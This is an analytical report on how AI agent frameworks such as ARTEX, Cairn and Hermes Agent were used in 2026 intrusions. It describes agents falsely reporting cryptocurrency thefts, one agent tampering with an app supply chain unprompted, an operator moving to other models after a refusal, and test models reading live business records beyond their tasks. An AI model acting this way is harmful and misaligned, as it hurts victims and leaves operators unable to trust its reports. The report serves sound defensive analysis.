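By that time people had forked the project more than 12,000 times, or over 160 times a day on average. Forking takes a couple of clicks, and many GitHub users do it as a bookmark, so most of these people may never have run ARTEX. But forks normally survive when the owner deletes the original, so Autumn-27 could remove the official copy but not other people's copies.

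GitHub itself can remove far more copies. In *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub*, Van der Sar describes a legal notice against four files of a program that unlocks the paid features of a gaming app. GitHub applied the notice to the project's entire network of forks, affecting more than 100,000 repositories. Such a notice requires a legal objection to the copies, and ARTEX's open-source licence makes one hard to raise. Removing every copy from GitHub would still leave those on people's computers and other websites.

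Some distributors also do not want to cooperate. Cox (2026) spoke to several people who were still offering ARTEX on GitHub on 23 November, more than six weeks after the withdrawal. The article's title, *I'm not going to remove the repository*, comes from one refusal.

### Forks, renamed copies and ARTEX PRO

Estimates of how many copies remain differ widely. ARTEX had over 12,000 forks in October and more than 130 variants in late November, while UA.News mentions only dozens of copies on code-sharing platforms. These figures probably describe different things, since a fork starts as an exact copy and often stays one, while a variant presumably differs from the original. There was roughly one variant for every 90 forks, so few of the people who copied ARTEX seem to have developed it further.

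However, a few active developers can keep a program in development. The FBI's notice says that people continue to upload and update forks, some of them adapted for particular languages or regions. ScopeWeaver is one of the renamed versions. In November, an attacker could get ARTEX for free, either as an archived copy of the original or as a fork with newer features.

A commercial version, ARTEX PRO, is also available, and UA.News reports that ARTEX's developers announced a closed model for paying customers. The withdrawal therefore seems to have moved official development into a paid product rather than ending it. Selling ARTEX commercially from the start might have limited misuse, because a vendor can check its customers and refuse some of them. But the free version is still in circulation, so criminals have little reason to seek the paid one.

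The available counts can't show how much the withdrawal slowed ARTEX's spread. The totals from Check Point and Censys both date from November, and neither company published a comparable figure from before 8 October. The withdrawal clearly didn't stop the spread, because Infrawatch saw the number of ARTEX servers rise sharply in early November, about a month after the original disappeared. But CrowdStrike's report had made the tool famous only a day before its author took it down, and the publicity may have attracted new users faster than the withdrawal deterred others.

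Later counts may be harder to interpret. Scanners recognise a console by its name or by other features that stay the same across installations, and a renamed fork can change these. If the number of visible ARTEX consoles falls, operators may have stopped using the tool or switched to versions that the scanners don't yet recognise.

The withdrawal also left authorised testers without an official free version. They can pay for ARTEX PRO or use a stranger's fork, but malicious code is easy to hide in a fork of a hacking tool.

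## Records recovered from attackers' servers

Check Point found ARTEX consoles on the internet, ten of them so badly configured that its researchers could read their databases, including the operators' instructions and the agents' messages. Other security companies have recovered similar material from other attackers. These records are the most direct evidence available of what criminals and spies do with the frameworks.

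### What an operator's records contain

In the FortiGate campaign, Team Cymru could tell that the attacker's server had run CyberStrikeAI but not whether the tool had carried out any part of the attack. An operator's own records can show what a tool did. ARTEX, for example, saves the goal, the tasks it created from that goal and the agents' findings, so an investigator can separate what the person requested from what the software generated.

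The security company CloudSEK found an unusually large collection of records in a directory that an attacker had left open. CloudSEK's *AI agent driven offensive operation* describes well over 100,000 files, including transcripts of agent sessions, a folder for each target, stolen credentials and a history of the operator's commands. Researchers can check an agent's claim to have stolen data when the data is found along with the transcript.

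These records need checking because AI agents wrote much of them, and agents make mistakes. The records can also be incomplete. An operator can delete files, and if someone later sells the stolen data, the sale probably happens elsewhere and may not appear in the server's records.

### Who leaves a server open

The ten databases represent about 0.6% of the live installations Check Point counted, and they weren't a random sample. Neither was the wider set of cases in Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* (2026), which covers March and April. The report states that every operation it documents came to light through an attacker's error or a model provider's monitoring, and none through the victim's own defences. An attacker who secures the server and runs an open-weight model on private hardware avoids both kinds of discovery.

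These records come from attackers who left their databases open, which could distort the findings in either direction. Such attackers are probably less skilled than average, so their results may understate what a good operator achieves with the same software. But people who are careless about a server's settings may also supervise their agents less, which could partly explain Check Point's finding that operators mostly left the agents alone.

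### Three campaigns in Check Point's databases

Most of the campaigns in the ten databases were opportunistic attempts to make money, according to IT-Online. The targets included cryptocurrency services, payment companies and gambling sites. In three of the campaigns, the agents collected far more than the operator could use:

| Campaign | Length | Targets | What the agents collected | What the operator could use |
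|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Signing certificates** | 14 to 29 October 2026 | 10 app-signing services | More than 300 certificates with passwords | 3 certificates |
| **Game accounts** | About 5 days | 13 trading sites | More than 190,000 sets of login data | About 6,000, by estimate |
| **Cryptocurrency** | 4 days | 292 objectives | 230 security findings | Nothing |

An iPhone normally runs only apps with a valid digital signature, and a code-signing certificate lets its holder sign them. The operator of the first campaign wanted certificates, possibly to resell, and used two ARTEX consoles to attack ten grey-market services that sign unofficial apps. After that, the operator mostly asked about progress and which target was closest to the goal. The agents searched the systems they had broken into for certificate databases, then tested what they had taken, for example by checking whether each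 password worked and whether Apple had revoked the certificate.

Three of the certificates, about 1%, passed every test. Each would let its holder sign any iOS app, including a malicious one.

In the second campaign, the operator named 13 websites where people trade accounts for Chinese mobile games and told the agents to get the login data stored there. Spider's Web reports that some of the sites kept this data in ordinary files that anyone could open over the internet. The agents collected more than 190,000 logins for one game, Honor of Kings. About 3.3% of a tested sample still worked, which is the basis for the estimate of 6,000 working logins.

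The agents made it easy to find the right public file among the systems of 13 websites, a task that takes patience but no skill to open the file once found. In the other campaigns, too, they often exploited kinds of error that specialists have known about for years, such as weak passwords and missing access checks. This fits Microsoft's judgement that ARTEX brings no new attack techniques.

### False reports of success

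The operator of the cryptocurrency campaign wanted the agents to steal any funds they could reach. Over four days, the agents produced 400,791 messages and 230 findings. Some were serious, including exposed databases and flaws that let an outsider run code on a server. In several cases, agents also told the operator that they had withdrawn cryptocurrency, but the operator's wallet had a balance of zero and no transactions.

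The agents had misread replies from the services they were attacking. A web service's reply marked "success" may mean only that the service processed the request, not that any money moved. An agent that accounted for this would check the wallet before reporting a theft. This check is usually easy because most cryptocurrencies have a public record of transactions.

In the certificate campaign, the agents had better tests of success, because a password either opens a certificate or doesn't. Requiring agents to check the wallet would probably have prevented the false reports in the cryptocurrency campaign, but it wouldn't have earned the operator anything, because the thefts had failed.

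The campaign still caused damage. When the first attempts brought in no money, the operator let the agents look for more victims themselves, according to Spider's Web. While investigating the systems behind a cryptocurrency wallet, one agent found credentials that let it change files in a cryptocurrency service's online storage, which contained the service's iPhone apps. The agent worked out that it could compromise the apps' distribution, altered a file and confirmed that the change had gone through.

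Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack because it reaches victims through a supplier they trust. The owners later restored the original file, and Check Point found no evidence that the operator profited.

The agent attacked a supplier without being told to. That is a better example of initiative than the 400,791 messages, which could be mostly repeated failures. IT-Online reports that the messages came without further prompting after the operator set the initial goals. The operator decided to widen the search, however, so the campaign did not run entirely unattended.

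### What the agents cost

Check Point estimates that the models used in the certificate campaign cost between $700 and $1,500. The agents processed about 36 billion tokens, which is 36,000 million, so the average price per million tokens was:

- **Low estimate:** $700 ÷ 36,000 = about 2 cents
- **High estimate:** $1,500 ÷ 36,000 = about 4 cents

Dividing the same totals by the three valid certificates gives $233 to $500 each. The stolen certificates cost about $2 to $5 each overall, but nearly all of them were useless for the operator's purpose.

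Check Point based its estimate on DeepSeek's official prices, although Spider's Web reports that the agents also used Kimi, from another Chinese developer. The estimate covers only the models, not the operator's time or the servers. The average price is probably low because agents resend much of the same text at every step, and providers often charge less for repeated text.

IT-Online reports a token count of 167.5 million for the cryptocurrency campaign, which is only about 420 tokens per message. The count may leave out text that the agents sent repeatedly, in which case it isn't comparable with the 36 billion.

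These costs are low enough for one person to pay, and they change which targets are worth attacking. If an operator can sell one working certificate for more than $500, the campaign covers its model costs even with a 99% failure rate. A criminal who had to pay skilled people for two weeks of work would need a much higher return.

### The South Korean financial institutions

CrowdStrike also learned about its first ARTEX case partly because the attacker had mistakenly left directories containing prompts, session histories and ARTEX's settings open to the public. TechRadar describes break-ins at two banks. The attacker got into a loan inquiry service for brokers at one and a mobile system for employees at the other, and obtained sensitive data from both.

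Infosecurity Magazine dates the campaign from late September to early October 2026. The directories had been online since mid-August, and file names in them suggested that the attacker was also interested in payment and gaming services. The attacker had therefore probably attacked other targets, or at least prepared to, before turning to the banks.

CrowdStrike assessed with moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, the company thought the attacks were likely the work of one person based in China. If so, one person with a free framework broke into two financial institutions, which is more worrying than anything in the cryptocurrency campaign Check Point reported.

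The attacker ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash but also used Claude Code and Grok, so ARTEX should not be credited with all of this activity. A capable person could have used a general coding agent for the difficult parts and ARTEX for the routine scanning, or the other way around.

### VAPOR PANDA's 200 targets

CrowdStrike's second case involves a more experienced attacker, a China-linked espionage group that the company has tracked since 2021 and calls VAPOR PANDA. The group began using ARTEX on 17 October 2026, and over the next 11 days it used a single controller to target more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) lists foreign ministries, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telecommunications providers among the targets.

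Estimates of how many of these attacks succeeded depend on the standard of proof. In its report, CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine organisations, less than 5% of the targets. The group had installed BloodAlchemy, a backdoor that lets an intruder return, at all nine. CrowdStrike then told the news site CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140 targets, or roughly 70%, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The larger figure includes organisations for which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that an intrusion had succeeded.

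Both figures could misstate the attackers' real success. The agents in the cryptocurrency campaign reported thefts that hadn't happened, so if CrowdStrike relied on VAPOR PANDA's agent records for some of the 140, that total may include break-ins that never happened. Nine is probably too low, because investigators can rarely examine every victim's systems. At one point the operator also asked the agents to find Windows machines without CrowdStrike's Falcon monitoring software, where CrowdStrike would have had more trouble seeing what happened.

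Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's work on hostile groups, told CyberScoop that a human intruder typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Agents waste many of their commands, so the number of organisations the group could work on at the same time is better evidence of scale. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike as saying that the agents followed several routes into a target in parallel and changed approach when one failed. CrowdStrike judges that this probably lets one operator try more techniques against more targets than they could manually.

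The planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens during a single intrusion, which would cost between $27 and $58 at the average price in Check Point's certificate case. The same amount of planning for each of 200 targets would have cost less than $12,000, excluding the worker agents that carried out the plans. Those prices are unlikely to limit a state-backed group. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* says the group may also have saved money by running models on its own equipment.

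### What the human operators still did

VAPOR PANDA's operator gave the agents specific tasks as well as asking about progress. The transcripts that CrowdStrike recovered contain messages in Chinese, labeled "human instruction", in which the operator told the agents to write webshells, extract network administrators' passwords and list which machines had security software.

The operator also supplied information that the agents couldn't have found. Before an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave an agent a 2022 export from the organisation's mail server, containing authentication keys that had probably not changed since. The agent used them to gain administrator access and read mailboxes, where it found settings for the organisation's virtual private network, the system that lets staff connect from outside. It reached the internal network by combining these settings with another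 key, which the operator said came from a May 2024 email leak. Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* connects this case with a breach at Greece's foreign ministry, but CrowdStrike did not name the organisation.

This intrusion depended on keys from data stolen years earlier. A criminal who had just downloaded ARTEX wouldn't have had them, so the case shows little about what the framework can do for a beginner. It does suggest that agents can help an established group use old stolen data that nobody had time to sort through.

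Attackers in another espionage campaign used Cairn, an open-source framework in which a model repeatedly reviews the known facts and chooses one next action. They too gave short orders, often little more than a domain name and a one-line goal, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026). But one task against a supplier to the semiconductor industry included the addresses of its remote-access systems and several shared passwords, which somebody must have collected beforehand.

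IT-Online's summary of the Check Point study says that attacks can run "almost entirely autonomously". iTnews reports that Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group sees no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking with no human involved. The disagreement is mostly about whether to count the decisions people make before an attack begins. The certificate agents ran for long periods without detailed orders, but a person had chosen the ten services and decided to steal certificates.

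### Why attackers choose cheap Chinese models

DeepSeek Flash models were the most common in Check Point's ten databases, and a DeepSeek model was the main one in both of CrowdStrike's cases. Price is an obvious reason. At one dollar per million tokens, the certificate campaign would have cost $36,000, or $12,000 for each valid certificate.

A cheap model is also good enough for many targets, since finding default passwords and public files depends more on repeated attempts than on advanced reasoning. The group that used Cairn seems to have kept the stronger model in reserve. It ran eight operations on DeepSeek V4 Flash and four on the more capable V4 Pro, and it switched to Pro to retry targets that Flash had failed to breach.

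The other 13 of the group's 25 operations ran on GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu. Attackers therefore don't depend on DeepSeek in particular. Its models are among the inexpensive ones that can do the work, and attackers could switch to another developer's model if prices or abilities changed.

Safeguards also influence the choice of model, but the evidence is thinner. Operators had set up American models on three of the ten installations Check Point examined. In the only case where Check Point saw safeguards interrupt the work, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused and the operator switched to more permissive Chinese models. The refusal delayed the operator but didn't end the campaign. The other seven installations had no American model, so refusals by American models during the campaigns can't have driven those operators away. They may have expected refusals, worried about losing an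 account, or simply compared prices.

The way investigators find these cases probably also exaggerates DeepSeek's share. An American provider that monitors its service can close an attacker's account before the attacker leaves much of a record. The provider may then report the case itself, and that report will be about its own models. Exposed databases are more likely to belong to attackers whose provider didn't stop them. A survey of both provider reports and exposed databases would probably show more use of American models than Check Point's ten databases do, though it might not show more successful attacks.

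### UAT-10147 and the PentestGPT question

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, reported on a Chinese-speaking criminal group it calls UAT-10147. The group broke into web servers mainly through known flaws. Its targets included government agencies, universities and gaming businesses in countries such as Brazil, Canada and Vietnam, according to CyberInsider.

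CyberExperts describes the group's use of AI-generated playbooks, scripts that automated exploits, and procedures for handling failures and checking results, and calls the arrangement semi-autonomous. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10147 deploys Spectre, a cross-platform implant with Linux rootkit and BYOVD capabilities* infers from recovered source code that AI may also have written parts of the group's rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence on a computer.

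It is unclear what role PentestGPT played in these attacks, or whether the name refers to the public research project. A program with that name on an attacker's server could be the 2023 assistant, the later autonomous version, a modified fork or an unrelated private tool. The version matters for estimating how much PentestGPT helped, because the criminals would have typed every command themselves with the 2023 assistant, while the autonomous version could have done much of that work for them.

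An investigator could settle the question by comparing the program files with the public code or by looking for the database where the autonomous version saves its tasks. Logs of individual break-ins would then show whether the group used it against real victims or only tested it.

The case is good evidence that a criminal group had made AI part of its routine, but weak evidence about PentestGPT. Any capable chatbot or coding agent can write a playbook or repair a faulty script, so the group could have done the AI work that Talos found without PentestGPT.

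### An attacker with a general-purpose agent

Some attackers use a general-purpose agent framework instead of one built for penetration testing. In July 2026 Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking attacker who used Hermes Agent, an open-source framework that can run commands, reuse saved skills and carry out tasks unattended. The attacker added hacking skills, connected it mainly to DeepSeek and sent it instructions through Telegram.

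The researchers recovered a session from 7 May 2026 in which they found no human input after the first task. The agent began with a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It found 84 installations and identified one running a vulnerable version, but that system lacked a setting the attack required. The agent concluded that Langflow was a poor target and compared ten other types of product by how many systems were online and which public exploits seemed promising.

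The agent chose n8n, a program for automating office tasks, and found 25,209 installations in China. It sampled about 100 and checked the versions on roughly 40. Three were vulnerable, but the attack needed a form that was open to the public, and the agent couldn't find one on any of them. It looked at more than 50 other systems with the same result, so the autonomous session compromised nothing.

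Unit 42 concludes that the attack failed only narrowly, because targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. That is true of any single such target, but the agent searched a fair number of systems and found none with the settings it needed. Even a flaw with the highest severity rating may be exploitable on only a small share of installations.

Unit 42 also writes that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in minutes. This seems exaggerated, because an ordinary script can check the versions of 40 servers quickly, and the attacker already had such scripts. The agent's more unusual ability was to recognise a dead end and choose a different product without asking.

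The agent's autonomous session produced no confirmed successes. In separate manual operations, the same attacker took data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler and ran commands on 11 installations of Marimo, a data analysis program. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026) pointed out that Unit 42 reported these results but also said it could confirm only three successes in the entire operation. Unit 42's report now presents both the three data thefts and the 11 Marimo intrusions as confirmed. The attacker tried more than 460 targets, so the success rate is about 3% if all 14 count and under 1% if only three do.

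Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told IT Brew that the attackers "weren't very successful" overall, and that the same was true of most AI attacks his team was seeing (*Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*). He spoke before any of the ARTEX campaigns came to light.

The attacker had also tried several other models and coding agents. Unit 42 suspects that safeguards on Western services limited their usefulness and pushed the attacker towards DeepSeek. OpenAI partly supports this, having told Unit 42 that its systems refused requests and disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. The Claude Code records are less informative because they contain only ten entries, mostly connection tests and checks of which model was running. None shows the attacker asking Claude to attack anyone, so the records don't show whether it would have refused.

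Unit 42 could read these records because the agent made a mistake. In response to a Telegram command, it started a file server in the attacker's home directory instead of a separate folder, which put the attacker's tools, target lists and session logs on the internet. The attacker had otherwise been fairly careful, clearing out exploit folders after use and limiting what Codex stored. Agents can therefore expose people who wouldn't have left a server open themselves, so careless operators dominate the sample of recovered records a little less than they otherwise would. The deletions also left gaps, including a missing file that had listed an unknown number of further targets.

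### GTG-1002

The best-known campaign with a commercial agent came before ARTEX. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude Code for espionage. It calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. Anthropic discovered the activity on its own service, so the case doesn't depend on an attacker leaving a database open. But a provider can see the requests to its model more easily than what happens afterwards on a victim's network.

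teiss' *When AI becomes the attacker* reports that an AI agent carried out roughly 80 to 90% of the tactical tasks in the intrusion, while people set the objectives and oversaw the results. This resembles the division of labour in the ARTEX cases, a year earlier and with a different model and different software. Attackers evidently didn't need ARTEX to hand most of the work to an agent. ARTEX made a ready-made version of such a system available to people who couldn't or didn't want to build their own.

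The percentage counts tasks without weighing their importance. The same method would count one task for VAPOR PANDA's operator, who supplied the Greek mail server's keys, and one task for the agent for every mailbox it then opened.

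## Incident investigations and government warnings

Most investigations start with a victim's logs, which investigators use to work out who broke in and which software they used. Open-source frameworks make the attacker harder to identify. Finding malware that a group wrote itself points to that group, but finding an open-source framework such as ARTEX narrows the list of suspects very little, because anyone can download it.

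### How investigators identify a framework

The most direct clue is the short label that programs usually send to identify themselves when they request web pages. @IT reports that two of ARTEX's default labels sometimes remain in its traffic. Finding either label is good evidence of ARTEX, but not finding one is only weak evidence that it wasn't used, because Microsoft has seen operators change both their labels and their internet addresses. Renamed copies may also use different labels. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups* mentions a copy called AntiFox, which attackers used to steal logins and get into victims' Amazon cloud accounts.

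Behaviour is harder to disguise, and Microsoft considers bursts of varied requests the most reliable sign of ARTEX. A security team can tell from these bursts that it is under automated attack, but another framework with parallel agents would produce much the same pattern, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of ARTEX.

Speed has the same limitation. In one case Microsoft describes, an agent went from searching GitHub for leaked credentials to taking data from a victim's online key store in five minutes. A person would struggle to work that fast, but a well-written script might be able to.

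Investigators can also look up the addresses an attack came from and check what else those servers were running. According to Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide*, Japanese investigators reportedly found ARTEX on six overseas servers that were targeting about 80 businesses. This evidence has the same weakness as the link between CyberStrikeAI and the FortiGate attacks, because a different program on the same server could have carried out the attacks.

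Amazon got better evidence from MadPot, its network of decoy servers. Some of the decoys imitated services that run language models, and ARTEX agents sent them requests between 3 October and 5 November 2026. The operators presumably thought they had found a model they could use. A request to a model has to include enough background for the model to answer, so Amazon received records of the agents' campaigns.

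The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* describes two of these campaigns. In the most prominent, the agents stole credentials for AI services and used them to pay for the search for more. The other targeted cryptocurrency exchanges and used live deepfake video to get past identity checks. Amazon concluded with only moderate confidence that several separate China-linked groups were responsible, even though it could read the agents' messages.

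### The ConnectWise Cloud Backup compromise

ConnectWise, an American company that makes IT management software, offers Cloud Backup, a service that copies customers' data from Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. Each Microsoft customer has a tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud for its accounts, mail and files. The backup application needs permission to read the data it copies, so the customer gives it standing access to the tenant. The application then signs in with its own credentials, without an employee typing a password.

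In October 2026 an attacker gained control of those credentials. The security company Huntress explained that anyone who held them could request access to any tenant where a customer had installed the application, according to Infobae's *Hackers vinculados a China usaron un sistema de IA* (2026). The attacker didn't need to find a weak password or an unpatched program at each customer.

The main events were:

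- **September:** a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 begins using ARTEX against organisations around the world.
- **10 to 14 October:** the group's servers try passwords on 327 accounts at eight organisations.
- **15 October:** ConnectWise notices suspicious activity, and the first public reports appear.
- **16 October:** ConnectWise says it is investigating attempts at unauthorised access.
- **17 October:** it finds that someone has had access to Cloud Backup's application identities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft*. The company takes several cloud services offline while it investigates.
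- **21 October:** Microsoft publishes its findings and attributes the compromise to Storm-0940, which it describes as aligned with the Chinese state.
- **26 October:** ConnectWise plans to start letting its partners restore data from existing backups.

Microsoft says the group used ARTEX to speed up reconnaissance, password spraying (trying likely passwords on many accounts) and the abuse of OAuth, a standard that lets an application act inside an account without the user's password. Inside some tenants, the agents examined the customer's systems, changed the credentials of other applications and tried to alter the roles of privileged users. An added credential can keep working after ConnectWise has replaced the stolen ones, so repairing the backup application did not necessarily remove the intruder.

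It is not known whether the attackers used ARTEX to steal the credentials. Computer Crime Research Center's *Microsoft Ties ConnectWise Cloud Backup Supply Chain Attack to China-Linked Storm-0940* (2026) notes that ConnectWise hadn't said how the attackers first obtained them. CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* reports that the group used an AI tool to compromise ConnectWise itself, but Microsoft's statement, as quoted in The Vanguard USA, describes the use of ARTEX only against the tenants, "after gaining unauthorized access". The difference matters for judging the framework because the stolen credentials were the most valuable part of the operation, and the group may have obtained them without ARTEX.

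### Three hours and 2,900 attempts a minute

Microsoft reported that in "multiple instances" Storm-0940 went from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in its cloud in less than three hours, though it said most of the targeting failed. In at least one case, the attackers gave an application the Global Administrator role, according to @IT.

The three-hour cases come from the wider campaign, not from the password spray of 10 to 14 October, although Help Net Security gives the three-hour figure straight after describing the spray, as if both belonged to one attack. The spray can't have led to those cases because it never got in. It produced more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, and Microsoft observed no successful ones, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains*.

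The spray peaked at 2,900 failures a minute. If the agents had kept up that rate, they would have finished in about 52 minutes instead of working on and off for five days. Microsoft also gives 2,900 attempts a minute for the sign-ins to ConnectWise's customers. Both runs may have reached the same speed, or Microsoft may have used the spray's peak in its summary of the whole operation. At 2,900 attempts a minute, trying each of 2,250 tenants once takes about 47 seconds.

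These numbers are weaker evidence of what AI adds. An ordinary script can send thousands of sign-in requests a minute, and Storm-0940 already knew how to do this. Almost two years before ARTEX existed, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group got into organisations through password spraying and brute-force attacks. The agents' work after a successful sign-in is more interesting, because every tenant has different applications and permissions, which a fixed script handles badly. Microsoft's three-hour figure covers some of this work, but there is no comparable figure for the group without ARTEX.

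### What happened to the 2,250 tenants

Reports differ on whether the attackers entered more than 2,250 tenants or only tried to. Infosecurity Magazine, summarising the FBI's notice of 13 November, wrote that the compromise "enabled access to" that many. The Vanguard USA wrote that it "gave access" to them, and Infobae's headline described the tenants as more than 2,250 breached companies.

Microsoft wrote that Storm-0940 used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in to more than 2,250 tenants". *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (News, 2026) quotes an FBI statement that refers to "attempted authentication against more than 2,250 downstream tenants". Both describe attempts, so the figure counts targeted tenants. The phrase "enabled access" is defensible only in the sense that the stolen credentials could have given access to those tenants.

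Microsoft said the group gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations" but did not say how many attempts succeeded. The best available count is from Huntress, which, according to Infobae, identified activity involving nearly 1,000 corporate accounts and confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 of them. If each corporate account is one tenant, that is about 7% of the 2,250 tenants. The true share may be higher, because Huntress could confirm only the sign-ins it could see.

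Even a successful sign-in doesn't prove that the attackers took anything, as Microsoft itself noted. ConnectWise said its existing backup archives were encrypted and showed no sign of compromise.

### How secure the attribution is

The public case against Storm-0940 relies heavily on shared IP addresses. Microsoft says that once the agents controlled the stolen application identities, they "continued to use the same IP range" to enter customers' tenants. Infobae reports that an address in early evidence from the ConnectWise attack matched one from the password spray.

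This is good evidence that the same operator, or at least the same supplier of servers, was behind both, but weaker evidence about who that operator was. According to Microsoft's 2024 report, Storm-0940 used passwords from a covert network, so the group has had help from shared infrastructure before. Two groups using the same network could leave the same addresses in victims' logs.

The targets also fit the group, which has gone after government bodies and defence companies for years. Microsoft may have evidence it hasn't published. ConnectWise agreed that a China state-aligned group "appears" to be responsible, but it cited Microsoft's intelligence among its reasons, so its assessment is not independent confirmation. CNA reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington didn't immediately respond and that Beijing regularly denies conducting such attacks.

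Microsoft's attribution is probably right. The claim that somebody used stolen ConnectWise credentials against thousands of tenants is much more certain, because it appears in several companies' records and doesn't depend on knowing who was responsible.

### The groups on Microsoft's list

On 25 November Microsoft named six groups it had seen "integrating ARTEX into their tooling". Salt Typhoon, Crystal Typhoon and Storm-0940 are Chinese, and Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet are North Korean. Infosecurity Magazine calls the sixth, Storm-3358, a Chinese-nexus group, while Infobae, citing The Register, says it operates from Cambodia for money. A criminal group with Chinese members could fit both descriptions.

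Salt Typhoon is the best-known name on the list. The White House confirmed in December 2024 that the group had compromised at least eight American telecommunications companies, where it stole call records and listened to the calls of people in government and politics. Those break-ins happened long before ARTEX's release, so they are evidence of the group's skill but not evidence about the framework.

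"Integrating" could mean anything from trying ARTEX on a test network to relying on it in every operation. Microsoft has described the ConnectWise campaign in detail, but its list includes no victims or success rates for the other five groups. The list is good evidence that ARTEX has spread among capable attackers, because Microsoft can observe a great deal of traffic to its own cloud, but it doesn't show how much these groups gained.

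Storm-0940 has remained active since October. According to Help Net Security, the cloud security company Wiz has seen the group target other IT and software suppliers to reach their customers' data. CrowdStrike considers the VAPOR PANDA campaign separate from Storm-0940's, so at least two China-linked groups began using ARTEX within about two months.

CrowdStrike also counted roughly 45 attacks by "agentic" adversaries in September and 126 in October before the month had ended, according to The Vanguard USA. Better detection could explain part of this nearly threefold rise, because the company had published its first ARTEX case on 7 October and by then knew what to look for.

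### What Google found in real intrusions

According to *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported on 30 October that attackers had used ARTEX, HexStrike AI and Cairn in break-ins. The group works with Mandiant, a Google company that helps organisations after such attacks. For HexStrike AI, this is far better evidence than the forum boasts of 2025, because it comes from people who examined the intrusions.

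Google's next report, on 16 November, makes the evidence look more limited. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* says that the analysts saw attackers experimenting with HexStrike AI and CyberStrikeAI. It is more specific about two other frameworks, reporting that attackers used Cairn in intrusion activity against American aerospace targets and that someone used a platform based on PentAGI to scan organisations in Asia from late August to early October. HexStrike AI has therefore appeared in real attacks, but no named victim or described result shows that it was useful in them.

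Google considers the current use of these frameworks unsophisticated but effective. In one case, attackers went from a compromised account to deep access in the victim's systems in 15 minutes. That does not include the time it took to get the account.

None of these investigations linked CAI or Villager to a confirmed intrusion, and no victim of Villager has been publicly confirmed despite its 10,000 downloads. Cairn is unrelated to CAI, despite the similar name. Google also reported in September that a China-linked espionage group had used another open-source framework, Phalanx, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Google's analysts clearly notice less famous tools, so the absence of CAI and Villager is somewhat informative. But defenders have published far more about how to recognise ARTEX than CAI or Villager, and investigators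 are more likely to miss a tool whose traces nobody has described.

### The FBI's notice of 13 November

The FBI warned that "a variety of malicious cyber actors" had used ARTEX since at least August 2026 against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and other sectors. Its two examples were the attacks on South Korean financial institutions, which exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people, and the ConnectWise compromise. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* points out that the notice does not attribute the attacks to any government or give a total number of victims.

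A warning from the FBI sounds like independent confirmation of what security companies had already said. Much of it repeats their findings:

| Statement in the notice | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Some intrusions reached privileged access in under three hours | Microsoft, according to Soha |
| Attackers mostly run ARTEX on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek Flash | Security researchers; it matches Check Point's ten databases |
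| More than 1,600 consoles were open to the internet | Security researchers; it matches Check Point's count of 1,608 |
| ARTEX altered systems that distribute iPhone apps | No source named; it matches Check Point's cryptocurrency case |
| The real number of installations is probably higher | The FBI's own judgement, shared by Check Point and Censys |
| People with minimal technical expertise can run complex operations | The FBI's own assessment |

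The FBI may well have seen more in its own investigations than it can publish. It asked victims for logs and other evidence, and would have little reason to issue a notice about a tool that worried only vendors. But readers can't conclude from the FBI's three-hour figure and Microsoft's that both organisations measured the same thing. CISA's statement that it had responded to numerous incidents involving such frameworks is stronger evidence on this point, because it describes the agency's own work.

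### India's warnings

India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, relied more openly on its own investigations. On 15 October it issued a critical advisory about two kinds of attack by AI agents. AI companies reported the first kind to the agency, saying their models had gone beyond their assigned tasks during testing and read business records on live Indian systems. In the second, criminals attacked Indian organisations for money using free "AI-native offensive-security frameworks".

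CERT-In learned of the first kind of AI attacker from the companies' voluntary disclosures. It found the criminal campaign through its own threat hunting, according to ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* adds that CERT-In also did forensic work on suspicious activity. The agency's follow-up warning of 4 November described a campaign that combined ARTEX with other frameworks. It is unclear how much of that campaign the agency investigated itself and how much it learned from others.

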